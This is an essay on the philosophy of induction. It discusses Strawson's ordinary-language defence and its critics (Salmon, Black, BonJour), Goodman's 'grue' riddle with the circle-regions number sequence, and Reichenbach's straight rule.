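Merlussi concludes that deduction is justified if and only if induction is, which seems too strong. Someone who doubts induction can describe how it might go wrong, such as a loaf that looks like all the others but poisons the person who eats it, but nobody can describe a case in which "A" and "if A then B" are true and B is false. The comparison still shows that people have to use some rule before they can justify any, so a rule is not faulty merely because it lacks a non-circular defence. This point supports Strawson better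 than anything he said about the word "deduction".

### Words that recommend

Strawson's argument from the meaning of "reasonable" is an example of what philosophers call the paradigm case argument. When someone doubts whether anything is really of a certain kind, his opponent points to the standard examples from which people learn the word for it. The method works fairly well for "solid". If a physicist says that tables are not solid because they are mostly empty space, one can reply that a table is just the sort of thing people call solid, in contrast to soup.

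In 1953 the British philosopher J. O. Urmson objected to this use of the method. According to Hutcheson, Urmson argued that paradigm cases do not settle questions about evaluative words, such as "good", "valid" and "reasonable", because people use these words to recommend things as well as to describe them. Suppose everybody in an office calls an employee "good" if he stays late. A newcomer can learn to use the word as her colleagues do and still ask, without misunderstanding English, whether it is worth having people stay late. Similarly, someone who knows which beliefs standard usage counts as reasonable can still ask whether anyone should value those beliefs above others.

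Other critics made much the same complaint. Rom Harré thought the argument from usage could convince us that people do accept inductive evidence as adequate, but not that they ought to. In a later essay, Salmon wrote that people's use of a type of inference, and their confidence in it, are irrelevant to whether it is justifiable. If their method is incorrect, the facts they cite are not evidence for their conclusion, even if they call them evidence.

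Strawson could reply that the newcomer's question makes sense only because she can appeal to something else, such as the firm's profits or her colleagues' health. Someone who asks whether reasonable beliefs are worth having would most obviously appeal to truth, because he wants to know whether being reasonable will help him believe what is true about tomorrow. Urmson's objection therefore needs an aim to complete it, and Salmon based his own criticism on the aim of truth.

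### Validation and vindication

Salmon borrowed a distinction that Herbert Feigl, a former member of the Vienna Circle, had published in 1950. To *validate* an inference is to show that an accepted rule covers it, and to validate a rule is to derive it from other accepted rules. To *vindicate* a rule or policy is to show that it suits some aim. A traffic warden can validate a parking fine by citing the by-law, and validate the by-law by citing the Act under which the council made it. But a resident who asks whether the by-law keeps the street clear for ambulances is asking for a vindication, which citing the Act doesn't provide.

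In these terms, Strawson's comparison with a legal system shows that nobody can validate inductive standards as a whole. Salmon called this claim innocuous. He and others who sought to vindicate induction wanted to know whether following the basic standards suits the aim of making true predictions, and they had never tried to validate the standards themselves. To hold that their question went beyond the limits of justification, Strawson would have to deny that vindication is a kind of justification, and Salmon found it hard to imagine any argument for that.

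The same distinction applies to the word "reasonable", which Salmon considered almost a synonym of "justifiable". It can describe a belief that accepted standards of inference sanction, or a method that is the best way to achieve one's ends. "It is reasonable to be reasonable" is trivially true only if the word has the same sense both times. If the sentence means that following the accepted standards is the best way to reach true beliefs, it is a substantial claim and might be false. Salmon allowed that the two senses might apply to the same methods, but someone would have to show that they do, and Hume had given reasons to think that nobody could.

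A particular rule can certainly be reasonable in one sense and not in the other. For centuries, physicians treated fevers by bleeding the patient, as the standards of their profession prescribed. They were reasonable by those standards, but they served their patients badly. Medical researchers learnt this by counting recoveries, and a defender of Strawson will point out that counting recoveries is induction. He may add that no further method could reveal the same kind of failure in induction as a whole, so the second sense of "reasonable" has no separate use in that case. This is a fair point about how people find things out, but the two senses are still different, since bleeding was harming patients before anybody counted recoveries.

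A defender of induction who has given up on showing that it leads to true beliefs might say instead that it leads to *reasonable* beliefs. Salmon attributed this move to Strawson and asked why reasonable beliefs are worth having. If they are reasonable because justified methods produce them, the defender has assumed that induction is justified. If they are reasonable simply because people reach them by induction, he still has to show that such beliefs are valuable, so the original problem remains. He might say that they are valuable for their own sake, but then people use induction because they like using it, whether or not it is good for anything. On this last view, Salmon wrote sarcastically, anyone who uses induction can call himself reasonable.

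Salmon expected the reply that the ordinary word "reasonable" carries both senses at once. He thought it probably does, but only because ordinary speakers have never heard of Hume's argument. This explanation is a little hasty, because Hume himself wrote in the *Enquiry* that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence, which is very close to Strawson's definition. So people can know the argument and still use the word in the ordinary way, but they cannot cite that use as an answer to the argument.

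### Whether inductive standards are a convention

Salmon argued that Strawson's position makes all knowledge of facts ultimately a matter of convention. If nothing can justify the basic inductive standards, then people have adopted them arbitrarily. Other people could adopt different standards and consider well established what we consider refuted, and no one could show that either set was better for finding out facts. We could not show, for example, that our standards were better than those of the tribe that trusted the entrails of birds. Salmon thought avoiding this result was so important that philosophers should keep looking for a justification.

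Strawson replied in the same journal in 1958 in a two-page note, "On Justifying Induction". Hutcheson gives the fullest defence of Strawson's 1952 chapter against Salmon, and directly addresses the charge of convention.

Hutcheson first points out that Strawson committed himself only to some very general truths about evidence, and left open whether anyone could justify more specific rules. Standards that went against even these general truths would not be inductive. But this does not reduce the difficulty, because if the tribe's method is not induction, one can still ask why people should use induction instead.

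Hutcheson's next reply is that the grounds for accepting or rejecting any method must themselves be inductive, so anyone who accepts or rejects a method has already accepted induction. The tribe would disagree, because they can ask the entrails whether induction will work. Max Black had pointed out that someone could use clairvoyance to assess induction just as well as they could use induction to assess clairvoyance. Salmon answered that this would be pointless if induction had an independent justification and clairvoyance had none. Hutcheson cannot use Salmon's answer against the charge that induction is a convention, because he has no independent justification for induction.

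Finally, Hutcheson argues that if induction is rational in every possible world, as Strawson claims, accepting it cannot be arbitrary. But a truth can hold in every possible world because of a convention. Bachelors are unmarried in every possible world because of how English speakers use "bachelor". If Strawson's principle is necessary because of what "reasonable" means, it may still be conventional.

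Hume's account of custom suggests a better reply. People can change a convention, as Sweden did in 1967 when it switched to driving on the right, but we never decided to expect heat from a flame and can't decide to stop. So Salmon was probably wrong to say that we *choose* our basic standards. But this reply answers only the charge that the standards are arbitrary. An expectation can be hard to resist and still be mistaken, as when many gamblers feel that red is due after a long run of black.

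### Black's self-supporting argument and its mirror image

Black thought that induction could support itself without arguing in a vicious circle. In an essay collected in his *Problems of Analysis* (1954), he considered the following rule:

*If most of the As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B, infer that the next A will probably be B.*

He then applied the rule to its own record:

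1. In most of the examined cases where someone has used this rule with true premises, in a wide variety of conditions, it has been successful.
2. So, probably, the rule will be successful the next time someone uses it with a true premise.

The argument uses the rule to support the rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls arguments of this kind "rule-circular". Unlike the crudest circular arguments, it doesn't include its conclusion among its premises. Black defended it by imagining a cautious person who has seen the rule work a few times and looks for further cases before trusting it. He argued that since failure in all the new cases would give this person reason to think the rule unreliable, success in most of them must give some reason to think it reliable.

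Salmon tested this by constructing a counter-inductive rule to match:

*If most of the As examined in a wide variety of conditions have not been B, infer that the next A will probably be B.*

Suppose that two people have each made a hundred predictions about the same loaves. One followed Black's rule and was right ninety times. The other followed the counter-inductive rule and predicted the opposite each time, so he was right ten times. The second man now looks at his record and argues:

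1. In most of the examined cases where someone has used this rule with true premises, in a wide variety of conditions, it has been unsuccessful.
2. So, probably, the rule will be successful the next time someone uses it with a true premise.

The counter-inductivist has made no mistake by the standards of his own rule. The rule has mostly failed so far, and by that rule he should infer that it will succeed next time. If the next loaf is nourishing, he is wrong again, with ten successes in a hundred and one attempts. That failure, like any later one, adds support for his premise that the rule has mostly failed, and so strengthens his case for using it again.

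Black's cautious person doesn't help distinguish the two cases. The counter-inductive man has also put his rule to a test it might have failed, since he can say which results would have counted against it. If his predictions had been right more than half the time, his rule would have implied that the next one would fail. He treats successes as bad signs and failures as good ones, while someone who follows Black's rule does the reverse.

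The two rules give opposite predictions about the next loaf, and each man has an argument that his own rule will succeed. Salmon concluded that neither argument supports its conclusion, because someone unsure which rule to use could not decide from them. He said the circularity enters when someone counts the facts in the premise as evidence for the conclusion, rather than as evidence against it or as no evidence. A person who distrusted Black's rule could accept that it had succeeded ninety times and take this as a sign that it would soon fail.

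Some versions of counter-induction are incoherent. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, finds that 50 per cent are red, 30 per cent white and 20 per cent black, and estimates each colour's share of the whole urn by subtracting its observed share from 100 per cent. His estimates are 50 per cent red, 70 per cent white and 80 per cent black, which add up to 200 per cent. Black's own counter-inductive method also led to contradictions. But Salmon noted that there are consistent methods with the same general character, so counter-induction in general cannot be ruled out as incoherent.

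Strawson could object that only one of the two men has *support* for his rule, since ninety failures in a hundred are not what anyone means by support. That is true, but the counter-inductive man can reply that he doesn't go by what other people call support, and his predictions will be the same as before.

People who already rely on Black's rule can defend his argument more modestly. The philosopher David Papineau said of such arguments that they are "not supposed to do very much". On this view, someone who uses Black's rule and finds that it has mostly failed has reason, by his own standards, to doubt it, so checking is worthwhile. Its defenders admit that the check cannot persuade a sceptic or someone who follows the counter-inductive rule. Merlussi draws a parallel with logic by imagining a community that accepts a well-known fallacy, inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A",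 and defends it with an argument that assumes the fallacy. Our argument for modus ponens is similar, but no one doubts modus ponens because of this community. So Salmon's counter-inductive case shows that a self-supporting argument cannot decide between rival rules, but it does not show that anything is wrong with Black's rule.

Black had another reason for thinking that no general justification was needed. He wrote, "Every inductive principle can be justified—but not all at the same time." One might justify a rule by a second rule, the second by a third, and so on without ever reaching a basic one. Salmon found this very hard to believe. People can keep supporting one inference with another indefinitely, but they use only a few rules to do it. Testing an inductive rule means checking how often it has succeeded, which soon comes down to counting cases and expecting the proportion to continue.

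Black thought that counting cases was useless without background knowledge. If we know only that all As so far have been B, and have no idea what As and Bs are, we can't judge whether to expect the next A to be B. Salmon agreed that people always rely on background knowledge, but said they must have got it by induction in the first place. That may be so, but it doesn't explain how anyone could have begun, since a person who counts cases has to decide which features to count.

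### Reason to think the conclusion likely

In his book *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998), the American philosopher Laurence BonJour stated more precisely what Strawson had left out. We need to know, of the conclusion of an inductive inference, whether "there is reason to think that it is likely to be true" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Such a reason need not make the conclusion certain, and it is hard to dismiss the question as a muddle.

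BonJour was attacking Strawson's argument from the meaning of "reasonable". Merlussi reduces that argument to two premises: inductive evidence is strong evidence, and it is reasonable to believe something on strong evidence. The conclusion is that it is reasonable to believe something on inductive evidence.

If both premises are true because of what their words mean, the conclusion must be too. BonJour replied that the conclusion is not true by meaning, at least if "reasonably" has the sense that matters to Hume's question. If he is right, either one of the premises is not true by meaning, or the argument uses some expression in two senses. Merlussi objects that BonJour never says which premise fails.

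The argument's two premises both look trivial only if the meaning of "strong evidence" changes between them. If it means evidence that meets inductive standards, the first premise is trivial, but a sceptic will dispute the second, because he wants to know whether beliefs that meet those standards are likely to be true. If it means evidence that makes a conclusion likely to be true, the second premise is trivial, but he will dispute the first.

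BonJour also objected that the first premise begs the question. Merlussi partly agrees. He thinks this doesn't make the argument unsound, since the premise may well be true, but it does mean the argument could not persuade anyone who already doubted induction. Strawson might not mind, because he wanted to show that the doubt made no sense rather than to convert a doubter. But then he needs some other reason for thinking so, and his comparison with the law provides one only against people who want a validation.

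Strawson has a better reply, which is to treat "likely" as he had treated "reasonable". On this view, when people call a conclusion likely they mean that the evidence supports it, so well-supported conclusions are likely by definition. BonJour then has to say what else he means by "likely". He might mean that most inferences of this kind, future ones included, have true conclusions. This is a claim about the course of nature, and Strawson thought people had good inductive evidence for it. Or BonJour might mean that evidence and conclusion stand in a relation that holds whatever words people use and that we can recognise by thought alone.

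BonJour believed in a relation of this last kind. *Bonjour's A Priori Justification of Induction* reports his claim that people can know, without relying on experience, that the conclusion of the standard inductive argument is likely to hold if a certain proportion of observed As have been Bs and the surrounding circumstances have varied suitably. This is very close to Strawson's principle about the number and variety of favourable cases. Both men thought a necessary truth connects such evidence with what it supports. Strawson thought it was necessary because of what "evidence" and "reasonable" mean, whereas BonJour thought reason could discover truths that are more than matters of definition.

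BonJour is right that a definition cannot show that inductive conclusions are likely to be true in the sense he wants. If "likely" only means "supported by what we call evidence", a person who hears that his belief about tomorrow is likely learns nothing about whether it will turn out to be true. But this doesn't show that the stronger connection between evidence and truth exists. If it does, Hume was wrong to think that reason could not provide it, and somebody can solve the problem by describing it. Otherwise, a person who wants to know whether his predictions will mostly come true can only look at how past predictions turned out.

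### Hutcheson's vindication

Hutcheson thought that Strawson had already given Salmon the vindication he wanted, though without using the word. Hutcheson found it in the argument about rival methods, together with the premise he added to it. He concluded that Strawson could not have meant to deny that vindication is a kind of justification, since Strawson provided one about a page later.

This may be a fair reading of Strawson, but the argument needs more work than Hutcheson gives it. Salmon had said that to refute the claim that induction succeeds if any method does, one would have to describe a possible world in which induction fails and another method works. One attempt is a country where every weather forecaster starts to go wrong as soon as her record is long enough for people to trust her. People who go by past success always start trusting a forecaster too late, while a man who listens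 only to beginners does very well.

The example fails because the inhabitants could notice that forecasters with long records go wrong, which would give them inductive grounds for listening to beginners. For induction to keep failing, the pattern would have to break once they noticed it, and then the man who listened to beginners would start to fail too. The claim is therefore harder to refute than it looks, but proving it requires specifying which rule counts as induction, what counts as success, and how long people may have to wait for it. Hans Reichenbach tried to do this for one rule. Strawson did not try, and Hutcheson admits that he specified no rule.

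Even a complete proof would show only that induction is a good bet if anything is. It would give no reason to think that tomorrow's prediction is likely to be true. The proof would be enough to answer Salmon, who asked only for a good choice among rules, but not to answer BonJour.

### Which versions of the question survive

The debate seriously weakened the bridging premise, the step from "no argument" to "no justification". A sceptic who applies this premise to every kind of inference has to reject modus ponens as well, since nobody can defend modus ponens without using it. If he applies it only to induction, he has to explain why induction needs a supporting argument when deduction does not. He might point out that we can imagine induction going wrong, but that shows only that induction is fallible. So Strawson was right that the failure to derive inductive standards from something more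 basic is no reason to abandon them. The request to turn induction into deduction can be rejected for a similar reason, though few people had seriously made it.

Strawson said it is a muddle to ask what the universe must be like for induction to be rational. He was right if "rational" means meeting inductive standards. But if it means using a method that tends to lead to true beliefs, the question is sensible, and part of the answer is that the universe must contain regularities simple enough for people to find.

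BonJour's question also remains, because a person can ask whether meeting inductive standards makes a belief likely to be true without demanding a guarantee or giving "reason" a special meaning. Strawson answered it by pointing to past experience. Perhaps nobody can give a better answer, or needs to. Still, someone who says this has understood the question and answered it as well as he can, but hasn't shown that it rests on a mistake.

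Strawson did least to address Salmon's question about the choice of rules. Suppose two people have each eaten ten nourishing loaves. One follows Laplace's rule of succession and gives a probability of 11/12 that the next loaf will nourish her. The other uses a more cautious rule and puts the probability only slightly above a half. Both become more confident with every loaf and give extra weight to loaves from different bakeries, so both respect everything Strawson said about the meaning of "evidence". They still disagree about how strongly ten loaves support the prediction, and the meaning of "evidence" cannot settle that.

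## Which regularities should be projected: Goodman's riddle of 1955

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that people can share the same evidence, count it in the same way, and still make contradictory predictions. By contrast, two people who disagree only about how strongly ten loaves support a prediction still expect the same thing of the eleventh. Like Strawson, Goodman thought philosophers should stop asking for a general justification of induction, and he presented his puzzle as the problem that would remain, not as support for Hume's sceptic.

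### How Goodman set the old problem aside

Goodman began with deduction. A logician can justify a particular deductive inference by showing that it follows a valid rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he thought the rule itself is valid because it more or less fits the inferences people already accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, people give up whichever they trust less.

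We sometimes change a rule of inference because it conflicts with our judgement about a particular case, and sometimes change the judgement instead. Traditional logic allowed the inference from "all As are Bs" to "some As are Bs". But "all trespassers will be prosecuted" may be true of a field nobody has ever entered, and it doesn't follow that some trespassers will be prosecuted, so modern logicians dropped the rule. By contrast, a man who knows two ninety-year-old smokers may infer that smoking is harmless, then withdraw the inference when someone reminds him of the rule against generalising from two cases. John Rawls later called the state in which rules and judgements no longer need adjusting "reflective equilibrium".

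Goodman thought nobody could achieve or demand more than this, for deduction or for induction. He thought Hume was basically right to trace induction to custom but had left the account unfinished. The old problem was to find a further reason why the whole practice is justified. Goodman considered this a pseudo-problem because Hume had shown that there could be no such reason.

This looks like Ayer's step from "insoluble" to "fictitious", but Goodman can support it with the parallel between induction and deduction. Agreement between rules and accepted inferences is easy to achieve, though, and Salmon's counter-inductive man achieves it too. Goodman can reply that this man's practice is not ours, but that doesn't give anyone the reason BonJour wanted for thinking our predictions more likely to come true.

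If Goodman was right, the remaining task was to write down the rules of good inductive inference, as logicians had done for deduction. Goodman found that an obvious first rule, that favourable cases support a generalisation, quickly fails.

### Copper, third sons and emeralds

If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that gives some support to the claim that all copper does. But if one man in a room is a third son, that gives no support to the claim that every man in the room is. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so the form cannot explain why only the first is any good. Goodman called generalisations like the one about copper "lawlike". Their instances support them, and they also apply to cases that never arise. For example, if this wooden spoon had been made of copper, it would have conducted electricity. By contrast, even if every man in the room happened to be a third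 son, it would not follow that the postman would have been one if he had walked in.

To show how hard it is to say which generalisations are lawlike, Goodman invented a word. Choose some future moment *t*, such as the start of the year 2040. Then:

*An object is grue if and only if either someone examines it before t and it is green, or nobody examines it before t and it is blue.*

A gemologist might record a thousand emeralds from Colombia, Zambia and Brazil, all of them green and all examined before 2040. By the definition, every one of them is also grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore each have a thousand favourable cases and no unfavourable ones, and the cases are equally varied because they are the same stones. Neither hypothesis has been tested on a stone from after 2040, so the lack of such tests is not an objection to the grue hypothesis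 alone.

An emerald first examined in 2041 will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue. One can construct as many rival hypotheses as one likes by replacing blue with red or yellow, or by choosing a different date, and each will have a thousand favourable cases.

The grue hypothesis implies that emeralds nobody has examined by 2040 are blue, and may always have been. It doesn't require any stone to change colour in 2040, though people often read it that way. A green emerald examined in 1990 is still grue in 2050, because the definition counts any green stone examined by 2040 as grue.

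Hume's appeal to custom does not help here. Observed emeralds have regularly been both green and grue, but nobody forms the habit of expecting emeralds to be grue. Hume did not explain why people form habits from some regularities and not others.

John Venn came close to this point in the nineteenth century. The economist W. S. Jevons had applied Laplace's rule of succession to a person who sees their first shark, accompanied by a pilot fish, and calculated odds of two to one that the next shark would have one too. Venn, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked whether the pilot fish had to swim in front and at the same distance, and whether the ocean, season and species of shark had to be the same. Until someone answers such questions, it is unclear which cases the rule should count. Bertrand Russell returned to induction late in life, in *Human Knowledge* (1948), and *Russell's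 New Riddle of Induction* (1979) argues that he made great progress there that historians of the subject have overlooked.

### Whether grue is cheating

Most people first object that "grue" is an illegitimate word because its definition mentions a date. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, made a similar suggestion in 1947 in reply to an early version of the puzzle. He proposed that a property is projectible, meaning that past cases give reason to extend it to new ones, if it has a definition that names no particular time, place or object.

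Goodman replied that whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are either examined before *t* and blue, or not examined before *t* and green. People who learned "grue" and "bleen" in childhood and met our colour words only later would need a date to define "green": a thing is green if it is either examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen. To them, "green" would be the suspicious word. Their definitions of our words have the same form as our definitions of theirs, so Carnap's test gives opposite results in the two languages.

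The English philosopher Richard Swinburne looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in how people apply the words. Someone with normal eyesight can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but to tell whether it is grue she must also know whether anyone examined it before *t*. Swinburne held that when the two kinds of property lead to conflicting predictions, people should project the one they can recognise without knowing the date.

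This is a real difference between the words, at least for creatures with eyes like ours, and it breaks the symmetry Goodman relied on. It isn't clear, though, why the colour of stones still underground should depend on which properties people can recognise without a calendar. Swinburne's test also doesn't help when neither of two rival patterns refers to a date, which happens in quite ordinary cases.

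### Five numbers and two ways to continue them

Nearly everyone who sees the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 expects 32 next. Harvey Mudd College's *Misleading Sequence*, a page for mathematics teachers, describes a geometric problem that produces the same five numbers and then 31. The problem is to count the regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points marked on it and no three lines cross at the same spot inside. One point leaves the circle whole, as a single region, and each later number in the series is the count after adding one more point.

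The formula is easy to derive. Begin with an undivided disc, which is one region, and draw the lines one at a time. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line that it crosses. The number of lines is the number of ways to choose two points out of *n*, written C(*n*,2). Any four points produce exactly one crossing, where the diagonals of the four-sided figure between them meet, so there are C(*n*,4) crossings. The total is therefore

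R(*n*) = C(*n*,4) + C(*n*,2) + 1.

For six points this is 15 + 15 + 1 = 31. The doubling rule gives 2^(*n*−1). The two formulas agree exactly for the first five terms and then separate:

| Term | Doubling | Regions of the circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 64 | 57 |
| 8 | 128 | 99 |
| 9 | 256 | 163 |
| 10 | 512 | 256 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 5,036 |

The error at the sixth term is about three per cent, too small to notice with rough measurements. Doubling gives twice the right answer by the tenth term and about a hundred times the right answer by the twentieth.

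Pascal's triangle explains why the two sequences agree for five terms. As Harvey Mudd College notes, the number of regions for *n* points is the sum of the first five binomial coefficients for the power *n* − 1, which are the first five numbers in a row of the triangle. A whole row adds up to 2^(*n*−1). With five points or fewer, the row has at most five numbers, so the sum includes them all and matches doubling. With six points, the sum leaves out the row's sixth number, which is 1, and the first five terms give no sign that this will happen.

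Whether doubling is the simplest way to continue the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 depends on how one looks for patterns. Someone who divides each term by the one before it gets 2 every time, assumes that the ratio will stay the same, and predicts 32. Someone else subtracts each term from the next and gets 1, 2, 4, 8. Repeating the subtraction gives 1, 2, 4, then 1, 2, then 1. If she assumes that this last figure will stay at 1 and works back up, she predicts 31. Both methods are standard ways to extend a series, and each gives a constant to extend, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them until someone says how to measure it.

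The first five terms also have other continuations. The product (*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)(*n*−4)(*n*−5) is zero for the first five terms and 120 for the sixth, so adding any multiple of it to the formula for regions leaves the first five terms unchanged. Subtracting a fifth of it makes the sixth term 7. Few people would take that formula seriously, but coincidences between more plausible patterns are common too. MathWorld reports that the mathematician Richard Guy illustrated his "second strong law of small numbers", "When two numbers look equal, it ain't necessarily so", with 75 examples published in two papers, including the circle.

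A mathematician can settle the question by proof once she knows what the numbers count. The next number is 31 if they count regions of a circle, and 32 if they count the layers in a sheet of paper repeatedly folded in half. Either way, she relies on information that is not in the five numbers. Someone extending a series of observations may also know something about what produces it, and this often helps more than the numbers do. But he, or someone before him, learnt it by induction, and so had to decide which patterns to extend.

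### Goodman's answer and its weakness

Goodman's own answer was that people should go by their record of past predictions. They have used "green", or other words that apply to exactly the same things, in a great many predictions about new cases, and have hardly ever used "grue". In his terms, "green" is much better *entrenched*. When two hypotheses have equally good records but make conflicting predictions, the one with the better entrenched words *overrides* the other. He used this idea to define projectibility for hypotheses. A hypothesis is projectible if and only if it meets all of these conditions:

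1. It is supported, so some examined cases fit it.
2. It is unviolated, so no examined case goes against it.
3. It is unexhausted, so some cases remain to be examined.
4. Other hypotheses override every hypothesis that conflicts with it.

Before 2040, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both meet the first three conditions. Since "green" is better entrenched, the green hypothesis overrides the grue one and is projectible. Where two hypotheses conflict and neither has better entrenched words, Goodman called both "nonprojectible", so his theory can't be used to choose between them. He also allowed a word to inherit entrenchment from an older one, because otherwise scientists could never make predictions with a new term, such as the name of a recently invented alloy.

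This gives the expected result about emeralds, but it seems to do so only by recording what people have habitually predicted, and the history of a word is no obvious guide to the colour of stones that nobody has seen. A community that had always talked of grue and bleen would find "grue" entrenched, and by the same rules would be right to expect blue emeralds after *t*. Saying that "green" became entrenched because predictions that used it came true doesn't help, since whenever a prediction that an emerald would be green came true before *t*, a prediction that it would be grue would have come true as well.

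Goodman could accept all this. He had given up trying to explain why the practice as a whole leads to truth, and wanted only to describe which predictions it counts as valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares his answer to Hume's, since both explain how people choose rather than why they are right to. Even as a description, his theory has had critics. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that it fails to solve the problem. The theory also gives a doubtful result for the five numbers. People have projected doubling far more often than C(*n*,4) + C(*n*,2) + 1, so entrenchment presumably favours 32, whatever the numbers count.

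### Natural kinds

In a 1969 essay, the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that projectible words are those that pick out natural kinds, groups of things that are really alike. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green emerald resembles a blue one, even if all of them are grue, so green emeralds form a kind and grue emeralds do not. Quine believed that people and other animals are born with a rough sense of similarity, and he used Darwin's theory to explain why it serves them well. If this sense is inherited, creatures whose sense of similarity led to successful expectations would have tended to leave more descendants.

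The appeal to kinds improves on entrenchment in one way, because it connects the words people favour with something besides their own linguistic habits. But it is hard to say what a kind is without relying on the judgements the theory is supposed to explain. One proposal is that a kind is a set whose members are all more similar to each other than any outsider is to at least one of them. Goodman had already found a counterexample, the set of everything that is red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden. Any two members share at least one of the three features, while every outsider shares none of them with some member. The set therefore fits the definition, but nobody would call it a kind.

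The appeal to evolution is also incomplete. All our ancestors lived before *t*, so a creature that sorted things by grue and bleen would have found the same food as one that sorted them by green and blue. A biologist might plausibly reply that eyes that respond to colour alone are easier to evolve than eyes that must also track the date. That explains why people expect green emeralds, but it doesn't show that undiscovered emeralds will be green. An inherited sense of similarity also couldn't explain how scientists learn to group things in new ways when they enter an unfamiliar field.

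None of these answers has won general agreement. By 1994 an annotated bibliography of the riddle had more than 300 entries.

### What Strawson's standards leave out

Strawson measured evidence by the number and variety of favourable cases. By that measure, the gemologist's notebook supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. If her belief should match the evidence, she should believe both to the same high degree, although they contradict each other about every emerald first examined after 2040. So the inductive standards Strawson described don't tell her what to expect of those emeralds.

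He could answer that his description was only a sketch. Nobody who understands the word "evidence" would say that a thousand green stones are evidence for a blue one, so the ordinary standards must already exclude "grue", even if no philosopher has written down how. This is a fair reply about emeralds, and it is quite close to Goodman's own view, since both men appeal to what people do. It is less convincing about the five numbers. Someone who predicts 32 and someone who predicts 31 can both speak perfect English and understand what evidence is. They disagree about which pattern to extend, and the meaning of "reasonable" doesn't settle that.

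Goodman's riddle shows that "follow inductive standards" is incomplete advice until the standards include some way of choosing which pattern to extend. Someone persuaded by Strawson to stop asking for a general justification of induction still has to make that choice, as forecasters do when they fit rival curves to the same data on AI. The riddle doesn't help Hume's sceptic, since it arises even for people who trust induction completely. It causes just as much trouble for those who hope to solve the problem of induction with a uniformity principle, because a world in which emeralds stay green is one in which they stop being grue.

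## Attempts to answer Hume's question instead, 1938–2019

One way to defend Hume's question against the charge that it is senseless is to try to answer it, since a senseless question has no answer, not even a partial one. Most philosophers who have tried since 1938 started from theorems about frequencies, samples or competing predictions. Nobody disputes the theorems, but people disagree about how much we can conclude from them about the next loaf of bread.

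### Reichenbach's bet on the long run

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher with close links to the Vienna Circle, accepted nearly everything Hume had said. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he agreed that nobody can prove the conclusion of an inductive inference, but thought people could still have a good reason to use induction, which would be a vindication in Feigl's sense. In his example, a physician tells a gravely ill man that an operation may not save him, but that nothing else could. That is a reason to operate, even if it gives the man no reason to expect to live.

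The aim Reichenbach chose was to find the proportion at which a series of observations settles down. Suppose someone tests loaves one after another and keeps a running record of the share that nourished. This share has a *limit* if there is some figure such that, for any margin, however narrow, the share eventually comes within that margin of the figure and stays there for good. His rule for finding the limit, often called the straight rule, is roughly this:

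*If m of the first n As have been Bs, expect the share of Bs to stay close to m/n as the series continues.*

Hume's bread is the special case in which every loaf so far has nourished. Reichenbach called each such prediction a "posit". A person who makes a posit acts as though it were true without claiming to know that it is, like someone who bets on a horse. They revise the posit when more results come in.

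The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in four steps:

1. Either the share of Bs has a limit or it does not.
2. If it has a limit, repeated use of the straight rule will find it.
3. If it has no limit, no method will find one.
4. So if any method can find the limit, the straight rule can.

The second step follows from the definition of a limit. If the running share has a limit, then after some number of loaves it stays within, say, two percentage points of that limit. From then on, anybody who follows the straight rule names a figure within two points of the truth. This step needs no assumption that nature is uniform, but nobody can tell from the record whether that stage has arrived.

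The third step is trivial as it stands, but finding a limit isn't the only way to predict well. Suppose loaves come in runs: one that nourishes, then ten that poison, then a hundred that nourish, then a thousand that poison, and so on. The share of loaves so far that nourish keeps swinging between about 9 and 91 per cent, so it has no limit. Someone who spotted the pattern could still predict every loaf.

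Reichenbach discussed the similar case of a clairvoyant and replied much as Strawson did about the weather-woman, that trusting the clairvoyant's record is itself induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, separates two levels of induction, one about events, such as what happens with loaves, and one about methods of predicting events. Reichenbach's reply shows that we could use induction about methods to recognise the clairvoyant's success, but not that induction about loaves would do as well as she does.

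A more damaging problem is that the straight rule has too many rivals. Take any correction that shrinks towards zero as the cases accumulate, and add it to the observed share. The new rule will find the limit whenever the straight rule does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a coin, in which the correction works out as (1 − 2*f*)/*n*, where *f* is the share of heads after *n* tosses. The two rules make these estimates of the long-run share:

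| Toss | Result | Straight rule | Rival rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Heads | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Heads | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Tails | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 | Tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Heads | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 6 | Tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Tails | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Tails | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 9 | Heads | 0.44 | 0.46 |

After a single head, the straight rule puts the frequency of heads at 100% and the rival puts it at zero. By the ninth toss their estimates nearly agree. Much stranger rules pass the same test. Someone could follow a counter-inductive rule for the first million loaves and the straight rule from then on, and she would still find the limit if there is one. Reichenbach's proof gives her no reason to switch sooner.

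Reichenbach knew about the rival rules. He recommended the straight rule because it is the easiest to use, which he considered a matter of convenience with no bearing on truth. The philosopher Franz Huber has defended him by comparing the rules to different systems of deductive logic, any of which a person may adopt because they all justify the same inferences. The comparison fails because the straight rule and its rivals lead to different predictions about tomorrow.

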